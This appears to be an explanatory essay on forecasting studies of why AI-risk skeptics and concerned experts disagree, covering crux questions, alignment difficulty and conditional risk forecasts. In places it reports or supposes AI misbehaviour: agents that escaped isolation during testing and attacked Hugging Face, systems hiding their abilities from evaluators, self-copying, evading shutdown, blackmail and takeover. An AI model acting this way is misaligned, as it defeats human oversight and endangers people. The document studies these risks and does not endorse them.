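The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The median probability participants gave was 25% among the concerned and 1% among the skeptics.

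Pairing each skeptic with each concerned participant gives 121 pairs. For 49 of them, this question (in its ten-minute or one-hour version) would narrow the gap more than any other about events by 2030. The next best question came first for only seven pairs.

Rosenberg and colleagues use a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael to illustrate the median result.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
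|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If an evaluator finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no evaluator does | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. The resulting VOD is 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues reduce the 22.7-point gap by that percentage and report that it would shrink to 21.48 points. Averaging the two possible gaps gives about 21.7 points, so either way the pair would end up roughly one point closer.

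If an evaluator found the abilities, the gap between Yael and Blake would grow by almost eight points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. But the evaluator is more likely not to find them, which would make Yael less worried, so the gap shrinks on average.

The expected narrowing is small partly because people cannot coherently expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average. If the finding has Yael's probability of 31.5%, the average gap stays at 22.7 points, and if it has Blake's 15%, the gap falls to about 20.9. The narrowing in percentage points therefore comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the finding is. Another pair disagreed about that far more, with the skeptic at 1% and the concerned participant at 55%, and the question would remove 23% of their disagreement.

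An unlikely answer also adds little to a question's score, even if it would change someone's mind a lot. The median skeptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an evaluator found the abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. For a person with exactly those numbers, the question scores about 1.8% of the maximum. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

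Participants disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Five of the concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points, but one would lower theirs from 60% to 3%. This participant reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to pass such a test would probably hide its abilities, so a system that displayed them and did no harm was probably aligned. Others thought a positive result would show that evaluators were doing their job, or would lead to a stronger policy response.

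### Three abilities in one question

The METR question also combines abilities that are not equally hard. One reader of the study wondered whether an AI system could avoid shutdown by renting computers from several cloud companies and running spare copies in case someone deletes one, or whether it would have to break into secure private computing clusters. The reader thought breaking in would take a team of human engineers and be much harder than the rest of the question for the most advanced models, which need specialised hardware.

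Two of the concerned participants with low forecasts also thought evading shutdown was much harder than making copies or acquiring resources. One explained that cloud computers keep logs that people could use to trace the copies. A "no" in 2030 could therefore mean that models had two of the three abilities and lacked only the hardest, which would be much less reassuring than if they had none.

A "yes" could be ambiguous too. One skeptic thought models might only barely meet the conditions. Another pointed out that the question was about what evaluators could get a model to do in a test, not what it would do unprompted in the real world. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine a system that resists a government's attempts to turn it off, while a skeptic imagines one that only technically meets the conditions. They would then give different conditional forecasts even if they would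 react the same way to the same event.

Evaluators' reports from 2026 already bear on the question. In August, METR described how AI agents had communicated with one another and attacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated. The attack is evidence that agents can gain access to resources nobody gave them. It does not establish that they could also copy themselves and survive a determined effort to shut them down, so it falls short of the finding the forecasters had in mind, though four years remain before the deadline.

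### Different questions for each group

The table shows the questions about 2030 that ranked highest for either group. The last two columns give each group's median percent of maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | VOI: concerned | VOI: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
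| Experts chosen by the concerned accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| An evaluator finds the three abilities | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 0.38% | 0.04% |
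| An AI system sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.03% |

Apart from war, the concerned group's best questions are whether researchers solve alignment, whether the people who study it become less worried, and whether models show signs of misalignment. A language model that never describes violence, whatever the input, would also reassure them, though they do not consider violent text an existential danger. Several explained that the question required strong theoretical evidence that the model was reliable, which would mean that researchers understood such models much better.

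The skeptics' questions are about physical danger and demonstrated behaviour, which fits their doubts that AI could kill everyone or would seek power by default.

Rosenberg and colleagues say the two groups' top lists do not overlap, except that each contains a question about the group's own peers. That result depends on their choice to rank questions by median value of information (VOI). Among events by 2030, the METR question ranks eighth for the skeptics by median VOI, but second by median percent of maximum. By the latter measure, evidence of dangerous abilities matters to both groups, and their interests overlap more than the lists suggest.

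The skeptics' ranking is also very uncertain. To see how much the rankings depended on who took part, the researchers repeatedly drew groups of 11 from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. Among the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above any given other question in about three quarters of the samples, but the order of most of the others was largely due to chance.

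### What this implies about alignment difficulty

The question about a theoretical solution to alignment provides the study's most direct evidence on whether people disagree about AI risk because they disagree about how hard alignment is. If experts accepted such a solution by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to 2%. By their own account, most of the danger they see depends on alignment remaining unsolved.

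The median skeptic's estimate would stay at 0.1% whether or not anyone solved alignment. That does not fit someone like B in the first section, whose estimate is low because B thinks alignment will probably succeed. Good news about alignment should lower B's estimate further, and continued failure should raise it. C, who expects the world to survive even if alignment fails, would have much less reason to react to either.

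The two groups also gave the same median probability of a solution by 2030, 5%, so disagreement about how soon experts will accept one cannot explain the gap. Their conditional forecasts suggest that they differ mainly in how dangerous they think a world without such a solution would be. Their medians would be nearly 24 points apart if both groups learned that alignment had not been solved by 2030, but about two points apart if both learned that it had.

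Some skeptics may still resemble B. They might expect researchers to solve alignment after 2030, or expect ordinary testing to work well enough without a theory. They might also distrust the experts who decide whether a solution counts, since the concerned group would choose them. In any of these cases, a skeptic could give a low estimate regardless of the answer to this question because they think alignment is manageable.

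So alignment difficulty seems to matter a great deal to the concerned group's risk estimates and little to the typical skeptic's. If the dispute were about a single belief, evidence on that belief should move both sides more evenly. However, the alignment-difficulty explanation is about how people rank misalignment and misuse by likelihood, and nobody asked participants how solving alignment would change that ranking. The concerned group would presumably lower its estimate of misalignment risk the most. If the skeptics' estimates really did not change, their rankings probably wouldn't either.

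### When peers change their minds

For each group, the most informative question about 2030 was whether people it already trusts would change their estimates of AI risk. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. If the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5%, the median skeptic's would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

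Neither group cared as much about the other's authorities. Of the nine skeptics with usable forecasts on the alignment researchers, seven would not change their estimates at all. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so the effect would depend on why the researchers had changed their minds. Learning the answer would widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%, because only the concerned person would react.

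Rosenberg and colleagues think people would be more likely to take their peers' change of mind as a sign of new evidence than to simply conform to their group. The concerned group expected to drop from 25% to 6%, which slightly supports this view, because someone who merely copied researchers who had halved their estimates would drop only to 12.5%. But participants may have imagined the researchers' estimates falling by much more than half.

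A better test would be to describe the new evidence to participants and ask for their estimates with and without the news that their peers had changed their minds. If the news about their peers still made a large difference, conformity or deference would be the more likely explanation. Either way, knowing that someone would follow their peers does not show which facts about AI the two groups disagree on.

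### Questions that hardly mattered

Some of the most discussed topics were weak cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate of existential risk based on whether US economic growth averages 4% or more from 2023 to 2030, whether AI systems write published review articles and popular apps on their own, or whether the US government requires testing of AI systems before release. Several other AI abilities were only slightly stronger cruxes. For example, both groups thought AI would probably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030, but whether it did would not affect the median skeptic's estimate.

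More than half of each group thought the growth question had little to do with AI risk. Some participants noted that the United States had grown by more than 4% a year in the late 1990s, so a return to that rate would not show that AI had transformed the economy.

The one question with a later deadline was whether, by 2070, world output would rise more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year. The concerned gave this a median chance of 43% and the skeptics 2%. It mattered more to the concerned than any question about 2030, scoring 8.93% of the maximum, but it scored only 0.02% for the skeptics.

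Participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimates. One concerned participant would change their estimate to 60%, because an AI system able to transform the economy would probably also be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Another would change theirs to 1%, because the question excluded output from AI systems outside human control, so the growth would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

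A question can score low even when its topic is important. Both groups considered instrumental convergence relevant to the risk, but a question about four published demonstrations of it scored zero for the median person in each group. One participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another said everything depended on who judged them. A score can also be low because opposite effects cancel out. A new safety law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to make governments act.

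People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. In the ten-minute version of a question about two increasingly destructive AI disasters, the concerned group's median estimate if the disasters happened was 37%. In the one-hour version it was 17%, below the group's starting median of 25%. The group also expected new AI policies to have little effect on its estimates, but three members lowered their forecasts during the study partly because of how society was responding to AI. Small differences between questions' scores therefore mean little.

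### Can interviews find better cruxes?

The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for informative questions more systematically. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. The interviewers asked each person to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then to name events that would substantially change that estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some events were conditional on earlier ones, forming a branching structure that the researchers call a conditional tree.

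The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each would affect their view of the risk. For comparison, they assessed ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions with deadlines from 2050 to 2070, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

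The best interview question, which scored 6.34% of the maximum, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. The next, at 3.55%, was whether AI systems would take important freedoms from many people by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The best of the popular questions, about the success of a project to align highly capable AI, scored only 0.28%.

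These results show that interviews can produce more informative questions than selecting by popularity does. Popularity is a fairly weak comparison, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions for many reasons, and hardly any of them are trying to find out whether AI will cause extinction. The scores also come from only eight superforecasters, and a question they found informative might be useless to an alignment researcher.

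McCaslin and colleagues found that both experts and superforecasters valued questions about concrete harms from AI, with weak evidence that experts were more likely to find questions about alignment informative. This matches the 2023 study, but the two studies are not fully independent, since Rosenberg and colleagues drew some of their candidate cruxes from McCaslin and colleagues' interviews. The experts were highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters relatively skeptical, so the difference could come from their professions, their forecasting skill or how worried they already were.

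## Long-term expectations and ways of reasoning

The questions about 2030 explained little of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned in the 2023 study, so much of the disagreement is probably about what they expect after 2030, or how they reason about it. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also surveyed both groups about AI's effects by 2100 and over the next thousand years. The answers include the study's only separate estimates for different sources of risk.

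### Powerful AI by 2100, displacement by 2450

Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The survey defined it as AI that a panel of economists judges to outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median probability that nobody would develop it by 2100 was 10% among the skeptics and 12% among the concerned, so the study gives the probability of development as 90% and 88%.

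The concerned and skeptical participants disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future and dominate people at least as much as people dominated other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

The researchers called three skeptics to ask why they expected such a long delay, and looked for reasons in the group's written forecasts. Some skeptics thought the last few percent of tasks might be both important and very hard to automate, as developers of self-driving cars have found. Others expected physical skills to lag behind cognitive ones, or AI to run out of useful training data. Two said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data much as humans do. The skeptics also gave a median chance of 20.4% that, by 2100, powerful AI would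 remain largely unused because of its cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% among the concerned.

These reasons could easily explain a delay of some decades, but it is less clear how they could explain one of 350 years. Rosenberg and colleagues list the delay among their open questions. The Forecasting Research Institute told a reader that a question about something like superintelligence was among those it most wished it had asked.

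The wording may also have widened the gap. The same reader pointed out that "displacement" could include people choosing to rely on AI advisers that serve them well, or slowly turning into artificial intelligences themselves. Some skeptics expected humans and AI to merge gradually, and they might answer "never" without believing that AI will stay weak.

### Which sources each group fears

The table shows each group's median probabilities for six bad outcomes by 2100. "Very low well-being" means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The median country in 2020–2022, Bolivia, scored about 5.7.

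| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics | Concerned divided by skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% | 18 |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% | 800 |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally, through accidents or side effects | 3% | 0.01% | 300 |
| AI, or humans using it, reduce the population by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% | 5 |
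| Very low well-being, mainly from human misuse of AI | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Very low well-being, mainly from misalignment, accidents or side effects | 1% | 2.5% | 0.4 |

The ratios in the last column come from unrounded figures.

By median, the concerned ranked intentional action by AI first among the sources of extinction and human misuse last, while the skeptics ranked misuse first. For very low well-being, both groups ranked misuse ahead of misalignment and accidents.

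The concerned group's forecasts add up to roughly 16% for AI acting without human direction and 2.5% for misuse. The skeptics' forecasts add up to about 2.5% and 4%. These totals leave out the fall in population because it mixes the two sources. By this measure, the concerned think harm from AI's own behaviour is about six times as likely as harm from misuse, while the skeptics think harm from misuse is somewhat more likely.

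The difference between the groups depends at least as much on the severity of the outcome as on its source. Skeptics gave much lower probabilities to extinction from every source, but higher ones to very low well-being from both sources. Source still matters, since the groups differed by a factor of 18 on extinction through misuse and by factors of 300 and 800 on extinction caused by AI itself. Disagreement about how hard alignment is could produce that pattern, as could disagreement about whether AI will have its own goals, as in the two viewpoints Field described.

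This is the study's closest evidence on rankings, but it is fragile. The skeptics' ranking for extinction depends on differences between one and three chances in ten thousand, which few people can judge reliably. The medians describe groups, so they may not match any one person's ranking. The researchers also discarded one skeptic's answers on four of the outcomes because of a wording mistake.

The categories also fit the usual risk sources badly. One of the researchers' examples of unintentional extinction was profit-maximising AI systems polluting the planet until it is uninhabitable, which many people would call misalignment.

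Adding medians can also mislead. The skeptics' six medians add up to 7.6%, which was also their median when the researchers asked about all six outcomes together. The concerned group's medians add up to 23.5%, but their median for the combined question was 35%.

### Different rankings or different dates

The researchers also asked when at least one of the six outcomes would occur.

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
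|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the total risk over a thousand years that Rosenberg and colleagues report, which is 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Adding the figures for the three periods instead gives nearly equal totals, 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the skeptics. The remaining difference between the groups could therefore come mostly from using medians.

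This agreement is weaker than it looks because the total combines extinction with very low well-being. Two people can both give "something terrible" a 35% chance when one means that everybody dies and the other means a global surveillance state. For the period before 2100, extinction makes up about two thirds of the sum of the concerned group's medians and less than 1% of the sum of the skeptics' medians.

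Skeptics, like the concerned participants, seem to expect a dangerous period that passes, but they place its peak about a century later. Their median forecasts put the risk at 12% for the 22nd century alone but only 20% for the following eight centuries combined, or about 2.4% per century. This differs from the fairly constant risk that Pascal, a concerned participant, guessed skeptics expected when he suggested that his own side saw this century as unusually dangerous.

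The skeptics may rank the sources of AI risk the same way as the concerned, but on a later schedule. If far-superhuman AI is centuries away, people misusing weaker systems could be the main danger until 2100, and misaligned AI could become the main danger afterwards. The medians suggest that the two groups' rankings differ before 2100, but the researchers did not divide the later risks by source, so the survey cannot show whether that difference would last.

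### Does the focus on extinction mislead?

The reader who thought the study's focus on extinction might be misleading later explained that only about a quarter of the existential risk they saw from AI came from outcomes that would meet the study's definition. In most of the takeovers they imagined, the economy would grow rapidly under AI control and a fair number of people would survive. In one scenario, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully and eventually own nearly everything, so humanity permanently loses control of its future although nobody is killed.

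The Forecasting Research Institute replied that it had wanted a broader definition but could not find one that forecasters could resolve clearly. Its concerned advisers also thought that extinction and collapse covered enough of the danger. At least one forecast supports the objection, though. The concerned participant who lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% tentatively gave a 10% chance to a takeover in which humans survive.

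A broader outcome shrinks the ratio between the groups' medians but not the gap in percentage points, as with the question about the death of 60% of humanity. For the six outcomes before 2100, the concerned group's median was less than five times the skeptics', but the gap was about 27 percentage points.

Even the broader survey mostly leaves out the possibility of a peaceful AI takeover. Participants would have had to count a world where people prospered under AI rule among the good outcomes. The best of these outcomes was a world with widely used powerful AI, no great loss of population and well-being above 8 out of 10. The concerned group gave it a 38% chance and the skeptics 13.5%. Some of that 38% may be worlds in which humans no longer control anything important, so we cannot tell from these figures how either group ranks a gradual loss of control.

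### Four areas of disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues found that most of the participants' written arguments about the risk fell into four areas: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. They did not measure how much of the gap each area explains, and people may argue at length about something that hardly affects their estimates.

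On timing, skeptics thought that AI capable of causing extinction would require fundamental breakthroughs and major advances in robotics, and they expected long delays before people put new technology to use. The concerned thought that combining or extending existing methods might be enough and that human-level AI would speed up AI research. They also doubted that AI would need robots, since it could act through computer systems or bribe and blackmail people.

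Robotics may matter less to the skeptics than their arguments suggest. Flint, a skeptic, said one of his side's best arguments was that AI would need a major physical presence in people's lives. Yet he gave a 75% chance that by 2030 an AI system could assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, and his risk estimate would stay at 1.1% whether or not that happened.

Disagreement about timing is not disagreement about alignment difficulty, although slower progress would give researchers longer to work on alignment.

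The dispute about dangerous goals is partly about alignment difficulty, or how hard it is for developers to give AI the goals they intend. One skeptic expected AI to acquire human values because developers would train it on human data. Stella, a concerned participant, replied that a system might imitate human behaviour in training without sharing the reasons behind it, and then act quite differently in a new situation.

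The two groups also disagreed about what a misaligned system would do. Skeptics thought that wiping out humanity would serve few possible goals, and that violence and deception would have serious downsides for the AI. Blake compared killing every human to hunting down every last cockroach on Earth, which nobody has seriously tried to do. Gus, another skeptic, put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%. The concerned answered that people would compete with the system for resources and might threaten it, or might die as a side effect of its projects. Someone could think alignment is very hard and still agree with the skeptics on this point.

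The third dispute is about whether killing everyone would remain difficult, which is a separate question from how hard alignment is. Skeptics pointed to places such as Iqaluit in northern Canada, which has almost 10,000 inhabitants and no road to the outside world. One noted that more than seven million people in Papua New Guinea live in rural areas at subsistence level. The concerned thought an advanced AI could first transform the world until hardly anyone lived beyond its reach, and could find methods that humans cannot imagine.

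Pascal suggested making progress on this question by asking what share of its resources an AI would need to use to cause extinction. Flint agreed that their estimate could change if the share was below 0.1%, and Claire, another skeptic, also took the point seriously. Pascal thought so small a share unlikely after 30 years of 15% annual growth, when the world economy would be about 66 times its present size, unless AI had invented radically new technologies. After 30 years of 30% growth, the economy would be about 2,600 times its present size, and extinction might take only a small share of an AI's resources. The dispute about killing everyone therefore depends partly on the dispute about how powerful AI will become, so the two should not count as fully separate causes of disagreement.

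Kim, a skeptic, argued that the more powerful an AI is, the less reason it has to fear people, so the systems best able to exterminate humanity may be the least likely to try. Pascal's calculation does not resolve this difficulty. But the argument holds only if self-defence is an AI's only reason to exterminate people. An AI that wanted Earth's materials for something else would have a reason even if it did not fear anyone.

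Skeptics expected society to respond to the risk, with developers testing critical systems heavily and governments acting once AI caused harm. One imagined AI systems that look for misaligned AI, much as an immune system looks for infections. Some argued that loud warnings reduce the risk by making a serious response more likely. The concerned pointed to the world's record on nuclear weapons and climate change. Riley, one of them, argued that a company may accept a small chance of causing a catastrophe because it would keep the profits while everyone shared the danger.

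Most of this concerns human institutions. It overlaps with the question of how hard alignment is where the skeptics expect tests and safeguards to work, because a system that hides its goals could pass a test.

A recorded call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, illustrates the distinction. Nearly all of Wesley's worry depended on two alignment problems: supervising systems more capable than humans, and preventing a system from only pretending to share its developers' goals. He thought humanity would be fine if researchers solved both, and would have about an even chance if they didn't.

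Blake did not claim that alignment was easy. Blake doubted that existing safeguards were sufficient, did not know whether people would invent better ones in time, and expected them to be haphazard and partly effective. Yet Blake put the chance of existential catastrophe at no more than a few in a thousand, which Wesley could not understand. This is one person's tentative view, and Blake admitted to knowing little about the technical details. Still, it is close to the position of the invented C, who doubts that alignment will succeed but expects the world to survive.

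### Two starting points

Blake was optimistic largely because the world seemed too complicated for a theory about its future to come true. Wesley asked why complexity should make humans any safer, since most of the unforeseen outcomes might also be bad for them. By the end of the call, Wesley thought these different starting points explained most of the gap between their forecasts.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a similar contrast. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as humans wiping out large mammals on most continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about whether it was more extraordinary for AI to destroy humanity or for humanity to survive alongside something much smarter.

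The groups also broke the problem into steps differently. Skeptics listed what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned listed what must go right for it to survive. Three skeptics named this as their main disagreement with the other side.

Dividing the same problem into steps in different ways can produce very different estimates, as an invented example shows. If catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 0.1%. If survival requires five successes, each with a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of catastrophe is about 41%. Both calculations are correct, but no one could consistently believe all the numbers in both. The way someone divides up the problem may shape their estimate, or they may choose the division that fits an estimate they already have.

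The researchers also thought the concerned were readier to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics wanted evidence from real systems. This overstates the difference. The concerned appeal to past cases when they argue from the fate of other species, and one concerned participant cut their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that modern humans' effect on other human species was less bleak than they had thought. The skeptics' argument that violence would do an AI more harm than good is theoretical. Both sides use past cases, and part of their disagreement is about which ones resemble AI.

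### Cause or description?

A difference in reasoning could be either a cause or a result of people's different estimates. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory of why the past is a poor guide, while someone who predicts continuity can point out that nothing of the kind has happened before. The concerned would then sound more theoretical even if they had no special liking for theory.

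Another reader argued that it is wrong to speak of different worldviews until someone checks whether people concerned about AI risk also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold. This can't be checked from the 2023 study because its participants discussed only AI. The researchers also chose participants for their risk estimates and noticed the differences in reasoning afterwards, without separately measuring how much anyone trusted theory.

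Rosenberg and colleagues also take the groups' low trust in each other's judgement as evidence of a deeper difference. They argue that people who disagreed only about facts would change their minds when they learned new ones. But the participants learned few new facts about AI's future in eight weeks, and they may still disagree about facts that nobody asked about, such as when superintelligence will arrive. The disagreement that remained after a few questions therefore need not be a difference in worldview.

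The contrast in reasoning describes the two groups well, but so far it is only a possible cause of their disagreement. Researchers could test whether it is a cause by measuring how much people trust multi-step arguments on unrelated subjects before asking them about AI. They could also randomly assign some people to list what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and others to list what must go right to avoid one. If the people listing what must go right gave much higher estimates of catastrophe, the way people divide up the problem would be at least part of the cause.

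### Personality and social factors

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that training, personality and social incentives might explain why people prefer one way of reasoning to another. They have little evidence about this beyond their impression that the skeptics were more conscientious. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary proposed that the concerned score higher on neuroticism, which would make the world seem more dangerous, and on openness, which would make them more willing to take strange ideas seriously. Stable traits would explain why eight weeks of discussion changed so little, and why the groups disagreed more about the distant future than about 2030.

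The survey results on long-term outcomes don't fit the first half of that theory well. People who see danger everywhere should give higher probabilities to most bad outcomes, but compared with the skeptics, the concerned gave a lower probability to very low well-being and nearly three times the probability to the best outcome. Openness to strange ideas fits the results better, since extinction and a world of unprecedented well-being are both far from ordinary experience. But simply believing that AI will be extremely powerful also fits them better, and it requires no difference in personality.

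Readers also argued about bias. One thought the concerned group had more reason to be biased, because if they are right, their work is among the most important in history, while superforecasters would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. Another doubted that these superforecasters were unbiased, because the institute had chosen them for their low estimates. An incentive to hold a belief is weak evidence that someone holds it for that reason, and nobody has measured how much incentives affected either group.

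## Forecasts of AI risk under slow and rapid AI progress

If people disagree about AI risk mainly because they expect AI to advance at different speeds, they should largely agree once they assume the same speed. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for forecasts that assumed particular speeds of AI progress. The panel has answered the institute's surveys about once a month since June 2025.

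*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts as prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI. They include 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

In the first three waves, forecasts of AI progress hardly differed by profession, but individual experts disagreed widely and were unsure of their own answers. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty. Those questions were about AI's progress and use, so the split may be different for forecasts of catastrophes.

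### Fixing the speed of progress

The panel uses three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also uses and summarises them. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can write a literature review as well as a capable doctoral student and do half the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe AI's abilities rather than its adoption, so all three are compatible with strict regulation.

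Asking people when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be can show only a correlation between their answers, such as the −0.25 among attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. A generally fearful outlook could produce that correlation by itself. When one person forecasts the risk under both slow and rapid progress, their temperament and profession stay the same, so the difference between the two forecasts reflects how they think speed affects the risk.

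Three invented people show what such answers can separate. For simplicity, they consider only the slow and rapid scenarios.

| Invented person | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 20% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| E | 80% | 2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| F | 20% | 2% | 40% | 9.6% |

D and E disagree only about how fast AI will progress, so their risk estimates match when both assume the same scenario. D and F agree about speed, but the gap between their estimates grows from six points to 30 when both assume rapid progress. E and F have similar overall estimates for different reasons, and a survey that asked only for overall risk would not show this difference.

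### What the experts answered

The table shows the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The survey, the panel's ninth wave, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, and used the 2022 tournament's definition of a catastrophe.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
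|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

A LEAP expert with the median forecasts who switched from being certain of slow progress to being certain of rapid progress would multiply their risk estimate for 2100 by five. But in the 2023 study, the concerned group's median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity was 32 times the skeptics'. Different beliefs about the speed of progress up to 2030 could produce a gap that large only if people's estimates depended on speed far more than the median LEAP expert's do.

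The medians do not show how widely experts disagree within each scenario, which differing beliefs about speed cannot explain. The closest evidence comes from the economic study, in which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and other groups to forecast the economy under all three scenarios and to give the probability of each scenario. They estimated how much of the disagreement came from each set of answers. Experts disagreed about long-run growth and employment mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they expected different speeds of progress.

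The economists' overall forecasts were also fairly close together, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario varied much more. D and F show how that can happen. People who think rapid progress is unlikely give its effects little weight in their overall forecasts, so those forecasts reflect little of their disagreement about the effects. Forecasts of catastrophe may follow the same pattern, but a result about economic growth doesn't show that they do.

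### Limits of the comparison

The scenarios specify AI's abilities only up to 2030. An expert who assumes slow progress until then can still expect AGI in 2045, and their 2% forecast for 2100 may come mostly from what could happen after 2030. Experts who assume the same scenario can therefore still disagree about timelines, and the fivefold difference probably understates how much AI's eventual abilities matter.

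Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that a conditional forecast may not answer the causal question people usually care about. An expert might think AI will advance rapidly only if companies and governments are racing one another and neglecting safety. Their risk estimate for the rapid scenario would then include the danger from racing and neglecting safety, so it would overstate the effect of speed itself.

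The two medians also cannot be combined into an overall estimate without a probability for each scenario. The panel's first waves asked experts what share of panelists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match to reality, and the average expert's answer was 23%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that this figure is not the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" might think it almost impossible that "rapid" will be the most common answer.

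A more general objection is that all these numbers are guesses. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of existential risk from AI are not based on any validated method, although one of its two writers advises LEAP and considers the panel extremely valuable. This objection applies less to the ratio between one person's two answers than to either answer alone. For example, if an expert exaggerates all small probabilities tenfold, both answers will be ten times too high, but their ratio will still be right.

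### How much of all catastrophic risk comes from AI

The panel also forecast catastrophes from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of one by 2100, compared with 10% for a catastrophe related to AI. The institute calculated AI's share of each respondent's total, and the median share was about 67% under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress.

These figures suggest that the experts think the speed of AI progress has little effect on the risk of other catastrophes. Under rapid progress, subtracting the 10% AI risk from the 15% total leaves about 5% for catastrophes unrelated to AI. Under slow progress, a 2% AI risk that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of about 6.7%, which again leaves about 5%. Both calculations are rough because they combine medians of different answers.

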